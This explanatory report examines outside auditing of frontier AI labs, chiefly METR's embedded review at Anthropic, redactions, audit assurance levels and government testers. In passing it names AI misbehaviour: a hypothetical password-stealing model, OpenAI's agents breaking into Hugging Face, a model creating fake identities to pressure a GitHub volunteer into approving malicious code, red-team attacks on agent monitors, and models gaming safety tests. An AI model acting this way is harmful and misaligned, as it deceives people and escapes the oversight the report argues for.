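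Some of the missing conditions could be in place fairly quickly if insurers charged more to cover companies that fail an audit and governments required every company to report incidents in the same way. Competition would be harder to change. In the 1980s most American electricity companies sold power in separate territories, so they lost nothing by letting another company's engineers examine their reactors. OpenAI competes with Google and would lose a great deal if Google's engineers examined one of its training runs, so its inspectors will have to come from outside the industry.

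## What outside evaluators and auditors can check

Outsiders can test a model, review what its developer has written about the risks, or audit the developer's controls. For the imaginary model that steals passwords when it gets stuck, a tester would give the model a task that it can't finish without a password and watch what it does. A reviewer would read the developer's report that the danger is low and judge whether the evidence supports that claim. An auditor would check whether the developer's alarms work, perhaps by imitating the theft and seeing whether anyone responds.

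| | Testing a model | Reviewing a risk report | Auditing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model before release, preferably also with its safeguards off | The full report, the evidence behind it and staff who can explain it | Logs, code, internal messages, staff at every level and permission to attack the controls |
| Who pays | Donors, governments or the developer | Mostly donors so far | The developer, if it hires an auditor under the Accord |
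| Who may publish | The tester, within limits set by its contract | The reviewer, after the developer removes confidential details | The Accord requires nobody to |
| After a bad finding | The developer decides whether to fix the fault, wait or launch | The developer may revise the report | The board committee should make sure that someone fixes the problem |

METR, a testing nonprofit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026 and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It came closest to auditing controls in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

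A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence poor. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small staff survey with crudely worded answers, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. Anthropic's report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that readers couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep them private.

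### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR called its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that data, which included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the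 unreleased models.

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured progress mainly with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for tasks with clear goals | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
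| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Not everyone on METR's team agreed on the figure of 2, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though hiring and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

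In informal polls, staff reported a much larger effect, saying on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole process goes about twice as fast. The 55% is invented to show how the work AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall gain.

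Inside access improved the answer, because someone who looked only at released models could have attributed the apparent acceleration to a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Mowshowitz notes that adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a one-off jump a less convincing explanation. He also writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for.

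### What Anthropic removed

The public can check only part of this work. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts.

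METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, since published methods for speeding up AI research would help careless companies too. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing bottleneck or an alarming forecast could give the same explanation, and METR recorded McCandlish's without endorsing it.

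Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic. Legislators could then judge the redactions without revealing the details to competitors, as long as nobody leaked them.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so no outsider has confirmed the company's figure of 6% for safety research.

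### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

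METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was literally true, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup in progress. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning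 threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by November.

METR published its work on 5 November. That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It is unknown whether METR's work prompted the change. By then the public had waited more than two months for the fuller account. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it would have made progress in that time that previously took more than four months.

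### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

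Outside evaluators with lasting access to a company could find problems that they would miss on a short visit. A tester who received a finished OpenAI model would not have known about the staff's decision in June to let a suspicious test continue. Someone who could read the company's internal messages might have questioned that decision before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those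 employees. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

In the November assessment, METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure and review reduce the problem, but such conflicts will recur because evaluators and developers want to hire the same small group of experts.

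METR was independent enough to criticise the August report and to announce that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away when it dislikes their findings. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

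### Proposals for full audits

The most limited proposal is for an outside reviewer to check whether a company does what its own safety framework promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers the practical choices: who does the review, what information they see, how they judge compliance, what they publish, how the findings affect a launch, and when the review takes place. It describes a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each, so a company could start with a modest review and extend it.

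Outside reviews are expected to make companies follow their frameworks more closely and to reassure staff and outsiders. They are also expected to cost money, create security risks and sometimes damage a company's reputation. The risk to reputation is partly intended, because it gives companies more reason to comply.

A compliance review is only as strict as the framework it checks against, and a reviewer can check little if the framework's promises are vague. The Accord's audits have the same weakness.

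Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits, in which auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and measure its practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, co-founded a nonprofit think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that its goal is to make such audits "effective and universal".

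He wants auditors to examine the whole organisation instead of one model at a time. An organisation's habits outlast any one model, and many of the failures in 2026, such as dismissing a warning about monitoring, would not have appeared in a model's test scores. In an interview with Lawfare, he also discussed what he calls the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly prepare a special version of a model for its auditors, or show them a monitoring system that it switches off when they leave.

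Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, including confidence that the company isn't cheating. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises their four AI Assurance Levels, which run from limited to very high assurance and give the auditor more access at each step. According to Fortune (2026), Level 1 resembles the outside testing that developers already arrange. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

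The Accord's published text guarantees an auditor none of the access in the right-hand column below.

| Level | What the audit could establish | What an auditor hired under the Accord would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a particular model behaved in tests over a limited period | The model before release, and some internal documents |
| 2 | Whether the company's claims and practices hold up, if it is mostly honest | Internal safety records, interviews with staff the auditor chooses, and permission to test the controls |
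| 3 | Whether they hold up even if some people try to mislead the auditor | Logs taken directly from the company's systems, unannounced checks and repeated visits |
| 4 | Whether rival governments could rely on the result in a treaty | Continuous monitoring that the company can't tamper with, and a way to find undeclared computers |

At Level 1, an auditor could discover that the imaginary model steals passwords. At Level 2, the auditor could also learn that the company had known this for a month and that its alarm had never worked. The auditor would need Level 3 if a manager had deleted the alarm's records.

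METR's autumn work at Anthropic falls between the first two levels. METR used interviews and internal data, which went well beyond ordinary testing, but it was studying the speed of research and did not examine most of the company's controls. When METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it warned that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game them.

A company could meet the Accord's 31 December deadline with a Level 1 contract, because the September text lets it choose an evaluator instead of an auditor. Anthropic mentioned the Accord when announcing METR's new access, so it may already count METR as its outside check.

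The contract should also specify who verifies that weaknesses have been fixed. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and in October 2026 they published the weaknesses they found. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, Bot Mutiny reported. An auditor with a right to return could repeat the attacks to check the fixes.

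In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra argues that auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. She wants outsiders to investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Competitors could then copy precautions that work, independent researchers could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies they assessed.

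She is right about the hardest questions, such as whether a model secretly pursues its own goals. But even without a mature science, an auditor can check whether an alarm rings or whether the company ran a test it promised. METR's November report fell well short of Cotra's standard of publishing the evidence, though not by METR's choice. Evaluators can meet that standard only if developers let them publish.

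### Government testers

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department. It was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to work with it in 2024 and have since renegotiated their agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release.

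Under the voluntary framework that followed in August 2026, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before its release. Government staff can draw on classified information that private testers don't have, and 30 days is long enough to run prepared tests for hacking or biological knowledge. It is short for an open-ended investigation. METR, for example, took eleven weeks to study one question. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent harm during the company's earlier internal use of the model.

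The center hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's annual funding at $10 million, about a seventh of what METR raised in commitments in six months.

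Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

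Publishing the results would be the simplest safeguard. The federal road safety agency releases its crash-test data, so a manufacturer or politician who disliked a result would have to dispute it openly. While the center publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a test found no problems or someone suppressed the result.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has about eight times the American center's budget. It tests models from the leading American developers and works with METR. It belongs to a government department, so ministers could put pressure on it too, but it provides a second official opinion that doesn't depend on the White House. However, it relies on the companies' cooperation and has no legal power to delay a release.

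Official testing can put outsiders at risk. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the incident, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed a dangerous fault before it did serious damage, but it also exposed a stranger to the model, so testers' safeguards need checking too.

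### Secrets, staff, fees and speed

Developers worry that outsiders will leak or lose their secrets. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

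Each additional evaluator is another place from which information can leak. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year (an invented figure), a company with five evaluators would face a risk of almost 10%. Much of this risk can be avoided by having auditors work on the company's premises and computers and take away only their conclusions. The risk is a good reason to set strict rules about where evidence is kept, but not to refuse access to it.

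A shortage of qualified people will be harder to solve. Fortune notes that it is difficult to find enough auditors, who need to understand both frontier AI and how to examine an organisation. METR's study took 27 person-weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, to answer one question at one company. At that rate, answering twenty such questions a year at each of the six companies that signed the Accord would take more than 60 full-time people. Large firms such as Accenture can supply people quickly, but few of those people will have trained a frontier model. AI can do some of the work. Anthropic gave METR free model access, and METR used most of it to analyse data.

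An auditor who relies on a developer's fees has a reason to go easy on it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

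The six signatories could copy this by paying into a shared fund and letting the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning assign the auditors. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a second AI auditor would need the developer's permission for access, while anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke from a chimney again.

An evaluator that refuses fees, as METR does, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on developers for access. A nonprofit known for studying frontier developers would lose much of its purpose if they stopped granting it access. A legal right of access would protect its independence better than any rule about money.

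Tests also become less informative over time. Models now score so highly on many of Anthropic's benchmarks that there is little room left to measure improvement, and Cotra warns that training may teach a model to do well on safety tests without making it safer. The industry's own Frontier Model Forum (2025) holds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. This is correct for testing, because the people training a model can design new tests as soon as they see something odd.

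Faster research makes the problem worse. If METR's central estimate is right, an annual audit at Anthropic now has to cover about as much progress as two annual audits did before. The auditor could return more often, or could start each check after a particular event inside the company instead of on a fixed date. One such event is the day most Anthropic employees can use a new model, which METR used to date the unreleased models it studied. An auditor who began work on that day would be checking the password-stealing model while it was still inside the company and had access to the company's code.
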